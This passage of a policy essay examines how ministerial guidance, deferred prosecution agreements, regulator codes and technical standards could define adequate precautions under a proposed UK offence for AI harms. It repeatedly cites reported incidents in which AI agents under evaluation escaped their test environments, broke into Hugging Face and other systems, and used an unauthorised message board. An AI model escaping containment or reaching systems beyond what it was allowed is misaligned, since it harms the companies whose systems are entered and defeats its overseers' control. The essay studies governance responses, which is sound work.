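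A company cannot settle such doubts by asking the British authorities about its own plans. The US Department of Justice gives formal opinions on whether proposed conduct complies with its enforcement policy on foreign bribery, though it released only 61 between 1980 and 2014. The lawyer Monty Raphael told the committee that many small British firms would value a similar service, but the committee recommended against reviving the Serious Fraud Office's former practice of giving such advice.

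### Why the government keeps it general

Ministers have a reasonable argument for refusing to be more specific. A small firm trading at home and a multinational working in corrupt countries need very different controls, and the government maintains that only broad principles are a practical way to advise both. Lord Gold, a Conservative member of the committee, defended this approach in the 2021 debate. He argued that the offence had succeeded because it made chief executives and boards review their own businesses, and that the limits on hospitality should largely be a matter of common sense. The range of firms in AI is just as wide, from a shop that installs a chatbot to a laboratory that tests hacking agents.

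General guidance is also hard to game. A company that knows compliance will not conclusively prove its procedures were adequate has a reason to keep looking for dangers after completing the list. Under a safe harbour, it could stop there, and its lawyers would focus on proving that it had completed every item.

Non-binding guidance costs the government little, since it needs no inspectors, licences or new agency. Some of the cost moves to companies, which have to pay advisers for the detail the guidance leaves out.

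Finally, a minister is answerable to Parliament for the text, unlike the members of a private standards committee. After the Lords review, for example, the government had to answer every recommendation in public and a minister had to attend a debate on them, but the committee could not make the government change the guidance. Lord Saville, who had chaired the committee, said in that debate that it had failed to persuade the government to adopt many of its suggestions on the guidance. Public pressure can also weaken a text. Transparency International UK (2019) warned that any discussion of the guidance must not become an indirect way of weakening the Act.

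The obvious weakness is that principles this broad may not decide a hard case. Slaughter and May's *Countdown to Compliance* makes a mild version of this complaint, calling the fraud guidance a very useful starting point but not a straightforward blueprint. A company with no anti-bribery policy and no training, like Skansen, falls short of the principles on any reading. But if a company has followed all six headings and something still goes wrong, the prosecution and defence will disagree about whether its precautions were proportionate to the risk, and both will cite the same guidance.

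### What the principles would tell an AI developer

No British minister has published guidance of this kind for an AI offence, but it is fairly easy to work out what the six principles would cover if adapted for one. Most of their content concerns how a company organises itself, and much of that would also apply to AI.

| Activity | What a developer could take from the principles | What it would still have to decide |
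|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Assess a model's risks before release, record the results, and repeat the exercise when the model gains new tools or abilities. | Which dangerous abilities to test for, how hard to try to bring them out, and what result should stop a release. |
| Containment | Use stronger isolation for more dangerous tests, check outside suppliers, and have a senior manager approve any test with reduced safeguards. | How strong the isolation must be, whether the agents may have any internet access, and what chance of escape is tolerable. |
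| Monitoring | Watch what the agents do, check that the controls work, and give staff a protected way to raise concerns. | Whether people must watch in real time, how much of the agents' activity they must review, and how fast they must be able to stop a run. |
| Incident response | Find out what went wrong, correct the procedures, and consider reporting the incident to the authorities. | Which near misses count as incidents, how soon to warn the victims, and whether to suspend similar tests. |

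The advice in the first column is worth having. A developer that ran hacking agents with reduced safeguards, without a written assessment or senior approval, would struggle to defend itself if a prosecutor could point to published guidance that recommended both. It would also find it harder to claim that nobody had warned it.

Some of the principles transfer badly, however. Due diligence on a sales agent relies on references, ownership records and career history, which a company can check. A new AI agent has no such history, so the nearest equivalent is to test it, and testing can cause the harm being tested for. Assessing bribery risk is desk work that never results in a bribe, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped during an evaluation. A developer would therefore need advice on how to assess the risk safely, which the bribery guidance did not have to cover.

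The monitoring that the Ministry of Justice suggests can also be too slow for AI agents. Financial controls, staff surveys and periodic reports to senior managers suit a bribery scheme that may run for years, but an agent can do its damage before the next report is written. Anthropic found its three intrusions only when it reviewed old evaluation runs. The sixth principle recommends this kind of review, but it came too late for the companies whose systems the agents had entered.

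Suppose OpenAI could show a jury a careful risk assessment for the July test, a senior executive's signature, an isolated environment and a team assigned to watch the agents. It would have some evidence under each of the six headings, but the jury would still have to decide whether the isolation was strong enough for those agents and whether the team should have noticed them using an unauthorised message board. A minister could add an example about isolating test environments, but if it resembled the existing case studies, it would list measures that a developer "could consider" without setting a minimum.

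In 2019 the government told firms that wanted more detail to consult their lawyers and trade bodies. An AI developer's lawyers would have to ask engineers about containment, and many of the best-qualified engineers work for the developer itself or its competitors.

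## Prosecutors as setters of the standard through deferred prosecution agreements

Lawyers advising companies on adequate procedures have very few verdicts to go on. Between 2015 and 2021, Skansen was the only company whose anti-bribery procedures a jury assessed. In the same period, the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes the most serious economic crime in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, concluded twelve deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs). According to *The UK Bribery Act* (Ibrahim and Osborne, 2020), companies glean what they can from the few prosecutions and settlements, and from occasional public comments by senior SFO staff. After 2021, the SFO went several years without another DPA, until the first half of 2026, according to Law360's *The Top White-Collar Crime Cases In 2026* (2026).

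Prosecutors also influence the standard when they decide not to charge. The SFO has to consider how likely the defence is to succeed when deciding whether it has enough evidence. If it thinks a company's procedures were adequate, it can drop the case, and other companies usually learn nothing from the decision.

### How a British DPA works

Parliament created DPAs in the Crime and Courts Act 2013. Only organisations can have one, and only for a list of economic crimes that includes failure to prevent bribery, tax evasion and fraud. The process runs as follows:

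1. The prosecutor invites the company to negotiate. No company has a right to an invitation. The prosecutor needs either enough evidence to charge, or a reasonable suspicion and good grounds for expecting to find the rest.
2. The two sides agree a statement of facts. The company need not formally admit guilt, but prosecutors can use the statement against it if the agreement later fails.
3. They agree terms. The company may have to pay a penalty, give up its profits, compensate victims, help to prosecute individuals and change its compliance programme, sometimes under an outside monitor. The penalty must be broadly comparable to the fine after a guilty plea.
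4. A judge holds a preliminary hearing in private and decides whether a DPA is likely to be in the interests of justice and whether its proposed terms are fair, reasonable and proportionate. At a final hearing the judge has to be satisfied that the finished agreement meets both tests, and gives reasons in open court.
5. The prosecutor brings the charge and the court suspends it. If the company keeps to the terms until the agreement expires, the prosecutor drops the charge. If it does not, the judge can end the agreement and the prosecution can resume.

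Judges applying the interests of justice test have considered how serious the offending was, whether the company reported it and co-operated, how its management and controls have changed, and how a conviction would affect innocent employees. The second test concerns the agreement's terms, including the size of the penalty.

American judges have much less say. In *United States v. Fokker Services* (2016), a federal appeals court ruled that a judge could not reject a DPA for being too lenient. American prosecutors can also use a non-prosecution agreement, which they do not file in court.

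### What three companies agreed to

Standard Bank signed the first British DPA in November 2015. Its sister company in Tanzania had paid $6 million to a local firm, whose chairman ran the country's tax authority, to help win the job of raising $600 million for the government. Prosecutors faulted Standard Bank for leaving its sister company to check the local firm. The bank's policy was unclear about deals involving two companies in the group, and its training did not cover them properly. Prosecutors did not allege that anyone at Standard Bank knew of a bribe. The bank paid about $32 million, including compensation to Tanzania. It also had to commission a review of its anti-bribery controls from the accountants PwC and act on the recommendations.

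The Rolls-Royce agreement of January 2017 covered bribery and related offences in seven countries over more than two decades, and cost the company £497 million plus the SFO's costs. Rolls-Royce had already hired Lord Gold, later a member of the Lords committee on the Bribery Act, to review its compliance, and the agreement required it to finish carrying out his recommendations. According to the Ministry of Justice, the judge approved a 50% discount on the penalty for "extraordinary cooperation", although the company had not reported itself. The Lords committee wanted companies that do report themselves to get a visibly larger discount, but the government only noted the suggestion.

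Airbus agreed in January 2020 to pay €991 million in Britain, as part of a €3.6 billion settlement with British, French and American authorities. The Serious Fraud Office did not ask for its own monitor, because the French Anti-Corruption Agency would check the company's compliance programme for three years.

In all three cases, much of the detail came not from the prosecutor but from an accounting firm, a lawyer the company had chosen, or a foreign agency. The terms also cover what the company must do next, whereas the statutory defence depends on what it had in place when the bribe was paid. Other companies can therefore usually learn most from the statement of facts, which can identify a specific gap, as it did for Standard Bank.

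### What prosecutors ask about compliance

The current British text is the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO Guidance on Evaluating a Corporate Compliance Programme*, published on 26 November 2025. It lists six decisions for which the SFO may have to assess a company's programme:

- whether to prosecute
- whether to offer a DPA
- what compliance terms or monitor to include in one
- whether the company has a defence to failure to prevent bribery
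- whether it has a defence to failure to prevent fraud
- what sentence is appropriate.

Improvements a company makes after the offence count in favour of a DPA, but not towards the defence. Efforts that fell short of the defence may still reduce the company's fine.

The SFO mostly repeats the ministers' six principles and states that no other formal interpretation of "adequate" or "reasonable" exists. It adds that it will look at how policies affect what staff do, and that an isolated failure does not prove that procedures were inadequate. It also wants controls against circumvention, such as regular audits to confirm that staff obtain the approvals the rules require.

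The Serious Fraud Office (SFO)'s director of legal services said in its *Refreshed guidance to evaluate corporate compliance* (2025) that the text gave organisations "clear expectations". The law firm WilmerHale disagrees. In *New UK SFO Guidance on Evaluating Corporate Compliance Programmes*, published on Mondaq, it argues that the guidance lacks specific and measurable indicators, and predicts that companies will keep using American and French guidance even if they have no connection with either country.

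The American guidance is more detailed, and it matters more because federal law has no general defence of adequate procedures. A company is usually liable for any crime that an employee commits in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Its compliance programme counts mainly when prosecutors decide whether to charge or settle, and when a court sets the fine. The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) tells prosecutors to ask whether a programme is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice. It then lists dozens of more specific questions, which the department says are neither a checklist nor a formula.

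In September 2024 the department added questions about AI. Prosecutors may ask whether a company has assessed how AI could affect its compliance with criminal law, what controls keep the technology to its intended uses, and what baseline of human decision-making the company uses to assess the technology. Nicodemus writes in *Worries DOJ is dumping AI responsibilities on compliance departments in ECCP update* that many compliance staff believed the department had stepped in because Congress seemed unwilling to legislate.

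### The American memorandum of December 2026

On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced further guidance for judging companies that develop, deploy or use AI, which the Trump administration now calls "Super Intelligence". The memorandum supplements the 2024 questions. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, sets out what prosecutors should examine:

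- Delegation: what the company allowed the system to do, who was responsible for overseeing it, and whether the controls were a reasonable response to the risks. Technical permissions and an instruction to "follow the law" do not prove that a programme is effective.
- Records: whether the company can give a reliable account of the instructions, warnings and decisions of its staff and of what the system did. Prosecutors should question a choice of "zero data retention", under which the provider of a model does not store prompts and outputs.
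- Failure: whether a programme that did not prevent misconduct still deserves credit because it gave AI enough attention and resources.

*DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) adds that early detection can count strongly in a company's favour if it leads to prompt repairs and self-reporting. It also reports that the department does not intend to be a "general regulator" of AI and does not require any particular technology, test or record-keeping method. Stephen Weiss, co-chair of the task force that helped prepare the guidance, was slightly more specific in the department's announcement, encouraging companies to limit what agents may do, monitor their effects in real time and welcome independent testing.

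These are sensible questions to ask about the break-in at Hugging Face. But Robinson also reports the department's view that an AI system's unexpected behaviour does not by itself create criminal liability, and that weak controls do not usually prove a guilty mind. An American prosecutor could therefore conclude that OpenAI's isolation was poor and still have no crime to charge, which would rule out a deferred prosecution agreement. Slabe's proposed offence, which starts from the harm, would remove that obstacle.

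### The appeal of a standard made by settlement

Prosecutors see a company's internal documents, interview its staff and learn how its controls failed, so they can ask for repairs that a minister writing general guidance would not have thought of. They can also revise their questions without waiting for Parliament or a test case. The Department of Justice has reissued its compliance guidance several times since 2017, including in 2024, while the British bribery guidance still dates from 2011. A company that ignores a DPA's terms may end up back in court, which gives those terms more force than voluntary guidance. In Britain, a judge has to approve the agreement and give reasons.

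The same flexibility makes the standard less dependable. Law360's *DOJ Outlines New Corporate Fraud Enforcement Priorities* reports that in October 2026 the Department of Justice told prosecutors to place "great weight" on a new list of factors when charging corporate fraud, including threats to national security and immigration offences. Similar conduct may then lead to a settlement in one year and no action in another. Prosecutors also choose whom to investigate, and a guide to evaluating compliance does not require them to open a case. The day after the AI memorandum came out, the former federal prosecutor Andrew Weissmann accused the department of not applying it to the chipmaker Nvidia, though one day is too short to establish a pattern.

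British policy is moving towards more settlements. The SFO said in April 2025 that, barring exceptional circumstances, it would invite companies that promptly report themselves and fully co-operate to negotiate a DPA. In October 2026 it gave company boards a direct line to its head of legal services to speed up talks, according to Law360's *SFO Opens Direct Line To Speed Corporate Self-Reporting*.

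### Acquittals after companies had settled

Companies have strong reasons to settle even a case they might win. A trial can take years, a conviction for bribery can shut a company out of public contracts, and a DPA brings a reduced penalty. Individuals facing prison are more likely to contest the charges, and when they have, prosecutors have often failed to prove the facts their employers accepted.

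Tesco's supermarket subsidiary agreed in 2017 to pay a £129 million penalty for false accounting. According to the statement of facts, three former executives knew about it. In December 2018 a judge stopped the trial of two of them because the evidence was too weak, and prosecutors dropped the case against the third the following month. Sarclad, a small engineering company, signed a DPA in 2016 over bribes to win contracts, and a jury acquitted all three people charged. The seismic equipment maker Güralp settled in 2019, and its founder and two colleagues were acquitted two months later.

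An acquittal means that the jury was not sure of guilt, so it does not establish that no bribe was paid. But Sarclad and Güralp had both accepted charges of failing to prevent bribery, and in a contested trial the prosecution would have had to prove the underlying bribery to the same criminal standard. WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026) concludes that a fact accepted in negotiations is quite different from one that a jury has tested.

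None of these trials examined whether the company's procedures were adequate. The judges who approved the DPAs did consider compliance, but they relied on papers that both sides wanted approved, and nobody argued that the procedures had been good enough. Their approval also does not bind a court that later tries another company.

### Whether imposed reforms change conduct

There is little evidence that these settlements improve behaviour. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett collected 255 American agreements from 2001 to 2012 for *Too Big to Jail* (2014). Most required changes to compliance, but only about a quarter provided for an independent monitor. Monitors' reports are usually confidential, so outsiders can seldom tell whether the changes worked. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2009 that the Department of Justice had no measures for judging whether its agreements were effective.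 In 2021 the department's second-in-command said that between 10% and 20% of its significant corporate settlements involved companies that had settled with it before. That is worrying, but it does not show how the same companies would have behaved without a settlement.

Jennifer Arlen and Marcel Kahan's *Corporate Governance Regulation through Nonprosecution* (2017) argues, mainly on theoretical grounds, that prosecutors should impose reforms on a company only where its managers benefit from tolerating misconduct while shareholders pay the fine. Otherwise, a large enough fine will make shareholders want effective compliance, and the company can work out for itself how to achieve it. Arlen and Kahan think prosecutors impose reforms too widely. An AI developer could well meet their condition for imposed reforms if its executives gain from releasing a model before their rivals do.

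Boeing's case is the closest to AI because it involved engineering. In January 2021 the company entered a $2.5 billion American DPA for deceiving the aviation regulator about flight-control software on the 737 MAX, after two crashes had killed 346 people. It promised to strengthen its compliance programme. Three years later, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. The Department of Justice then found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to implement an adequate anti-fraud programme, but settled with the company again in 2025. The judge criticised the new deal but concluded he had no power to block it.

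Boeing's 2021 deferred prosecution agreement dealt mainly with fraud and with what the company told its regulators, and much less with how it built aircraft, because fraud was the crime charged.

### What would carry over to AI developers

An offence based on harm would avoid Boeing's problem, since the terms could directly address the precautions that failed. Parliament would have to add the offence to the list eligible for DPAs, probably through an Act, because ministers can add only financial or economic crimes by order. The 2013 Act describes compliance terms as changes to policies or staff training, but its list of possible terms is not exhaustive, so a prosecutor could also ask for stronger isolation or an independent test of that isolation.

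The American questions about records would be the easiest to apply to AI developers. A prosecutor does not need to be an engineer to ask whether a developer kept its agents' logs, who approved the reduced safeguards, or when staff first saw a warning. Judging whether the isolation was strong enough takes technical knowledge, and the SFO's staff are mostly lawyers, investigators and accountants. Standard Bank's settlement relied on a large accounting firm for the review. The equivalent for an AI developer would be an outside evaluator such as METR, which depends on developers for access to their models and records.

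One agreement could have an unusually large effect in this industry. If OpenAI had settled a British charge over the July incident by promising to keep its test agents off the open internet and have staff watch them in real time, its few direct competitors would have read the terms within days. Their lawyers would probably have recommended the same measures, even if nobody had shown that they were necessary or sufficient to contain the agents. The published agreement might also omit the most important technical details, because describing a test environment's defences precisely could help somebody break them.

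## The case for codes issued by a regulator or an AI safety institute

A regulator can issue a code of practice that recommends precautions to a whole industry before anything goes wrong, whereas a settlement sets them for one company afterwards. Ministers can also issue guidance in advance, but a code usually has a specialist author and recommends particular measures. The statute that authorises the code normally lists the people the regulator must consult, and often sets the weight a court must give the code.

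### How Ofcom writes its codes

Ofcom, the communications regulator, issues codes of this kind under the *Online Safety Act 2023*. The Act places broad duties on social media and search companies, such as protecting users from illegal content, and the codes recommend ways to carry them out. One measure is to name a person who is accountable for dealing with illegal content. Another, for certain services, is to check uploaded images automatically against databases of known child abuse images. The procedure runs as follows:

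1. Ofcom drafts the code and consults on it. It must hear from the minister, the Information Commissioner, people who represent the companies, users, children and victims, and experts in fields such as human rights and emerging technology. For codes on illegal content, it must also consult experts in criminal law enforcement and national security.
2. Ofcom sends the draft to the minister, who must lay it before Parliament or direct Ofcom to change it. The minister can direct changes only on limited grounds, such as national security or public safety, and cannot dictate a particular measure.
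3. Either House of Parliament has 40 days to reject the draft. If the minister has directed changes, both Houses must in most cases vote to approve it.
4. Ofcom issues the code, which comes into force 21 days later. Ofcom must keep it under review, and can skip the consultation and the parliamentary stage for minor amendments if the minister agrees.

The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023 and gave Ofcom 18 months to submit the first draft codes of practice. According to HSF Kramer's *Online Safety Act Ofcom publishes illegal harms codes of practice*, companies had to assess their risks by 16 March 2025 and start applying safety measures the next day.

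Most of the safety duties did not apply until the first code on them came into force. Parliament could adopt the same rule for an AI offence. As with the bribery guidance, this would give fair warning but delay the start of the offence.

### What a company gains by following the code

The code provides a conclusive safe harbour, so a company that takes the recommended measures relevant to its service counts as having complied with the duty. A company that does not follow the code has not necessarily broken the law. Mishcon de Reya's *Protection of Children Codes come into force* (2025) explains that it may use other measures as long as it keeps a record of them. In any legal proceedings, the court must take into account any relevant provision of the code that was in force at the time.

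A safe harbour is easier to justify for online safety than for an offence based on harm. Ofcom enforces duties to run suitable systems, and a service can meet them even if some illegal posts get through. In a prosecution over an AI system, a serious harm has already happened. A safe harbour would acquit a developer that had followed every measure in the code, even if it knew about a danger the code did not cover.

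Parliament could avoid this by copying only the rule that courts must take the code into account, which would make the code one factor among several. British workplace safety law is stricter on defendants, because breach of an approved code counts as proof of fault unless the employer shows that it complied with the law in some other way.

The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI to prevent the development of AI that could overpower human authorities, resembles the workplace approach. A minister would make regulations prescribing precautions. Breaking the regulations in a way connected with the risk would prove that a company was reckless, unless there was evidence to the contrary. Following them would not guarantee an acquittal, because the court would also have to consider what further precautions the company took, how foreseeable the risk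 was and whether the company had ignored warnings.

The draft also contains a requirement that would improve any AI code. Before making the regulations, the minister would have to tell Parliament which threat each precaution addresses, how it should reduce that threat, and why the precautions together are adequate. The minister would then have to review this explanation at least every six months. A jury that knew what a precaution was for could judge much more easily whether a developer's alternative served the same purpose.

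### Principles or specific rules

Whoever writes the code has to decide how specific to make it. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a principle, such as that the most advanced AI systems should be safe and secure, with a rule, such as that developers must test for dangerous capabilities under a particular protocol. Rules give developers more certainty and cost less to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles are more adaptable and suit a regulator that is unsure what developers ought to do. Requirements can also fall between the two, and the right level of specificity can differ from one requirement to the next.

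Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles, having regulators and outside bodies watch closely how developers apply them, and urgently building up the regulators' own expertise. The regime should probably become more rule-based over time. They state the assumptions behind this advice:

- The risks are poorly understood and changing quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
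- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with uncertainty about what the regulator wants.

They accept that a code with more rules might be better if these assumptions are wrong. The assumption about uncertainty looks the weakest for a criminal offence. A developer can live with a vague principle if a regulator visits, criticises its practices and gives it time to improve. Under a failure-to-prevent offence without a regulator, a developer may not find out that its procedures were inadequate until it is convicted. Their advice therefore supports creating a regulator as much as it supports drafting the code as principles. Without a regulator, a code of principles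 would work much like the ministers' guidance on bribery.

Some precautions, such as keeping agents' logs for a fixed period, are already settled enough for a code to state them as rules. How strongly to isolate a test environment is less settled, so the code would have to state a principle and leave inspectors to judge each environment.

### Whether an AI safety institute should be the author

The UK AI Security Institute is the obvious British candidate because it already tests advanced models, some of them before release. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the government telling Parliament in March 2026 that this testing had found a large number of vulnerabilities, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had dealt with before release. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), reported the institute's finding that the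 length of the cyber tasks the most advanced models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Staff who make such measurements would notice early that a containment rule was going out of date. The institute also sells no models, so it has no commercial reason to keep the rules weak.

The UK AI safety institute's access to unreleased models depends on developers' goodwill, however. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper written after discussions with industry, academics and civil society, argues that making the safety institute a regulator would undermine its position as a trusted technical body. A developer that now shows the safety institute an unreleased model's weaknesses might stop if the findings could shape the standard used to prosecute it. Parliament could compel access, but a company can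 comply with a legal demand and still volunteer very little.

The two roles could also conflict at trial. A developer might tell the jury that the institute had tested the model before release and raised no objection. The institute would then have to defend its testing as well as its code. The institute also runs risky tests itself. Narayan's statement lists it, with OpenAI and Anthropic, among the organisations that reported incidents over the summer in which AI agents did things their operators had not intended. That experience may help it draft a containment rule, but it would be setting the standard for the kind of work it does itself.

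The institute's remit may also be too narrow. When the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), told a Commons committee that the new name reflected its focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. The break-in at Hugging Face fits that description, but a medical system that gives thousands of patients dangerous advice does not obviously fit it, even though it could cause enough harm to fall within an offence like Slabe's.

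MPs have also complained about how the institute answers to them. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to the institute's director that it had left a July request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months, then offered a date during the parliamentary recess. A scheduling dispute is weak evidence of unaccountability, but Parliament would expect quicker answers from a body whose code could decide whether a company is guilty of a crime.

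### Advice from the institute and a code from someone else

These objections are weaker if the institute only advises and another body issues the code. In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute recommended a version of this, in which Parliament would make the AI Safety Institute an independent statutory body that develops testing methods and standards but does not regulate. Its model was the National Data Guardian, who produces guidance on health data while the Information Commissioner's Office holds the regulatory powers. It also warned the government not to repeat what happened with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which was supposed to become independent but never did.

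Something similar already happens informally. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Lords in January 2026 that the institute's findings would inform existing regulators. Evidence published by UK Parliament also describes the institute's contacts with Ofcom. Parliament could make this formal by requiring the code's author to consult the institute, publish its advice where that is safe, and explain any departure from it. A prosecutor could then show that a developer had been told about a precaution even if the final code omitted it.

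The harder question is which regulator would issue the code. The minister Feryal Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, was asked in July 2025 whether the government would give the institute statutory powers, and replied that expert regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. But the break-in at Hugging Face happened before any customer was using the agents. Ofcom knows online content, and the financial and medical regulators know their industries, but none specialises in containing experimental agents. Parliament would have to create a new regulator or ask a minister to issue the code on the institute's advice. A minister could probably start sooner, but would have no inspectors to supervise developers between editions of the code.

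### Britain's position in late 2026

The government earlier committed to consult on legislation for the developers of the most powerful AI systems and to put the institute on a statutory footing, as Emma Radmore summarises in *Government responds on governance of AI*. As of early December 2026, ministers have not introduced such a bill. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which its directors published at the end of November, the institute still described itself as a research organisation within a government department. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament in April that the institute's role was to gather evidence on the risks and inform government decisions.

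Pressure for legislation has grown since the summer. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British arrangements. These include having no statutory powers to obtain access to models, no controls on internal deployment and containment, and no power to stop a developer. The first gap listed is the lack of a definition of the harms and of the acceptable risks, which anyone writing a code would need before deciding what precautions are adequate.

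### The American bills

California came close to giving this work to a public body in 2024. Its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to avoid critical harms. Amendments removed a proposed state division for advanced models and left an existing agency, with a nine-member board, to issue guidance and auditing rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it selected models by cost and size without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. SB 53, which California passed a year later, relies on developers to publish their own safety frameworks.

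The federal government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), cannot make binding rules. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) reports that it was called the AI Safety Institute until the commerce secretary renamed it in 2025, and that a Senate bill would authorise it to develop voluntary standards with industry. A House committee approved a separate bill in June to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The text from the House Science Committee (2026) would keep it inside NIST, the standards agency, under the name Center for AI Security and Innovation.

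Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a tougher proposal from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. It would require the most powerful developers to submit their models to a Department of Energy testing programme before putting them on the market.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to a regulator's code. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, after public notice and comment, and would review the requirements at least once a year. Large developers would have to publish and follow frameworks that meet those requirements, and pay for an annual outside audit. The very largest would also have to hire a verification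 organisation, licensed by the Under Secretary, to report at least every six months on whether their precautions were adequate. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

Unlike the British Acts, the bill defines adequacy. A developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. Learned Hand's test instead compares the cost of a precaution with the risk it removes. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $10 billion and an expected catastrophic loss of $1 billion, and a $1 million safeguard would halve that loss. Under Hand's test, leaving out the safeguard would be careless. Under the bill's definition, the developer's precautions are acceptable without it, because the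 benefits already exceed the risk. The Under Secretary would have to use the minimum requirements to make developers adopt such safeguards.

Under the bill, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The break-in at Hugging Face caused no harm on that scale. But "loss of control" of a model would count as a critical safety incident, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in within 72 hours. The bill also gives licensed verifiers, but not developers, almost complete immunity from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, so a developer could meet every federal requirement and still face a negligence claim.

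An earlier draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have assigned CAISI to certify the verifiers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critical post on LessWrong, argues that the Act would create an unprepared and underpowered office, and points out that the office could raise the computing threshold for coverage but never lower it. That is a serious weakness if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

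In early September the bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported later that month that no AI bill that committees approved over the summer had reached a vote of the full House.

### The EU AI Office

The European Union already has a public body with the powers that the British and American institutes lack. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and access to a model, including its source code, and can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also order a provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market, and can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million,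 whichever is higher.

Although the AI Office has these powers, outside experts rather than the office drafted the detailed code of practice for such models. The Commission can impose its own common rules if the office finds the code inadequate.

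## The case for consensus technical standards

The EU relies on standards bodies for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The AI Act states in general terms what these systems must achieve, and the standards bodies, which are private organisations, write the technical detail. A company that follows the resulting standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must treat its system as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show that it does not. Parliament could attach a similar rule to a failure-to-prevent offence.

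Standards bodies use "consensus" to mean general agreement without sustained opposition from any important group on a point of substance. Members can dislike parts of a text and still let it pass, but a standard is unlikely to require much more than its main participants will accept.

### How a standard acquires legal force

The European Commission begins by sending the standards bodies a request that lists the legal requirements it wants them to cover. For the AI Act, it asked CEN and CENELEC, whose members are Europe's national standards organisations, to cover ten areas, including risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards. According to the Commission, experts from industry, academia and civil society join the committee through their national bodies, and Commission officials attend meetings to check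 the work against the Act but do not draft.

The national bodies then put the draft out to public enquiry. The committee addresses the comments, the national bodies vote on a final text, and CEN and CENELEC publish it. The standard is still voluntary at that point, and it gains legal force only if the Commission decides that it accurately reflects the Act and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Under the EU's general framework for product law, member states can object to a standard that falls short of the legislation, and the Commission can decline to cite it.

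Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a system that meets a harmonised standard cited by the Commission is presumed to conform to the Act. The Commission says this moves the burden of proof to public authorities, which must disprove conformity. The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses, so each harmonised standard has an annex matching its clauses to articles of the Act. Companies may use another method, but they must then produce their own evidence that it satisfies the law.

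As a fallback, Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver a text that departs from the request or neglects fundamental rights. It can do so only if it also does not expect to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable time. A company that follows the specifications gets the same presumption, while a company that does not must show that its own solution is at least as good.

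The fallback would suit a criminal offence, because a public authority could fill the gap if the experts failed to agree. But the EU has been reluctant to use it. Under a recital to the Act, reproduced by Springlex (2024), the Commission should consider before stepping in whether technical complexity explains the delay. When the standards for high-risk systems ran late, legislators postponed the rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026).

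### EN 18286, the first standard cited under the Act

The first standard to complete the process was EN 18286:2026, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it took effect under the Act on 14 October, through Commission Implementing Decision 2026/2274. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated a week later, confirms that it was the only harmonised standard published for the Act by then.

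A quality management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures a company uses to try to ensure that its products meet certain requirements. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a public enquiry draft, defines "quality" as compliance with regulatory requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The final text may differ in detail.

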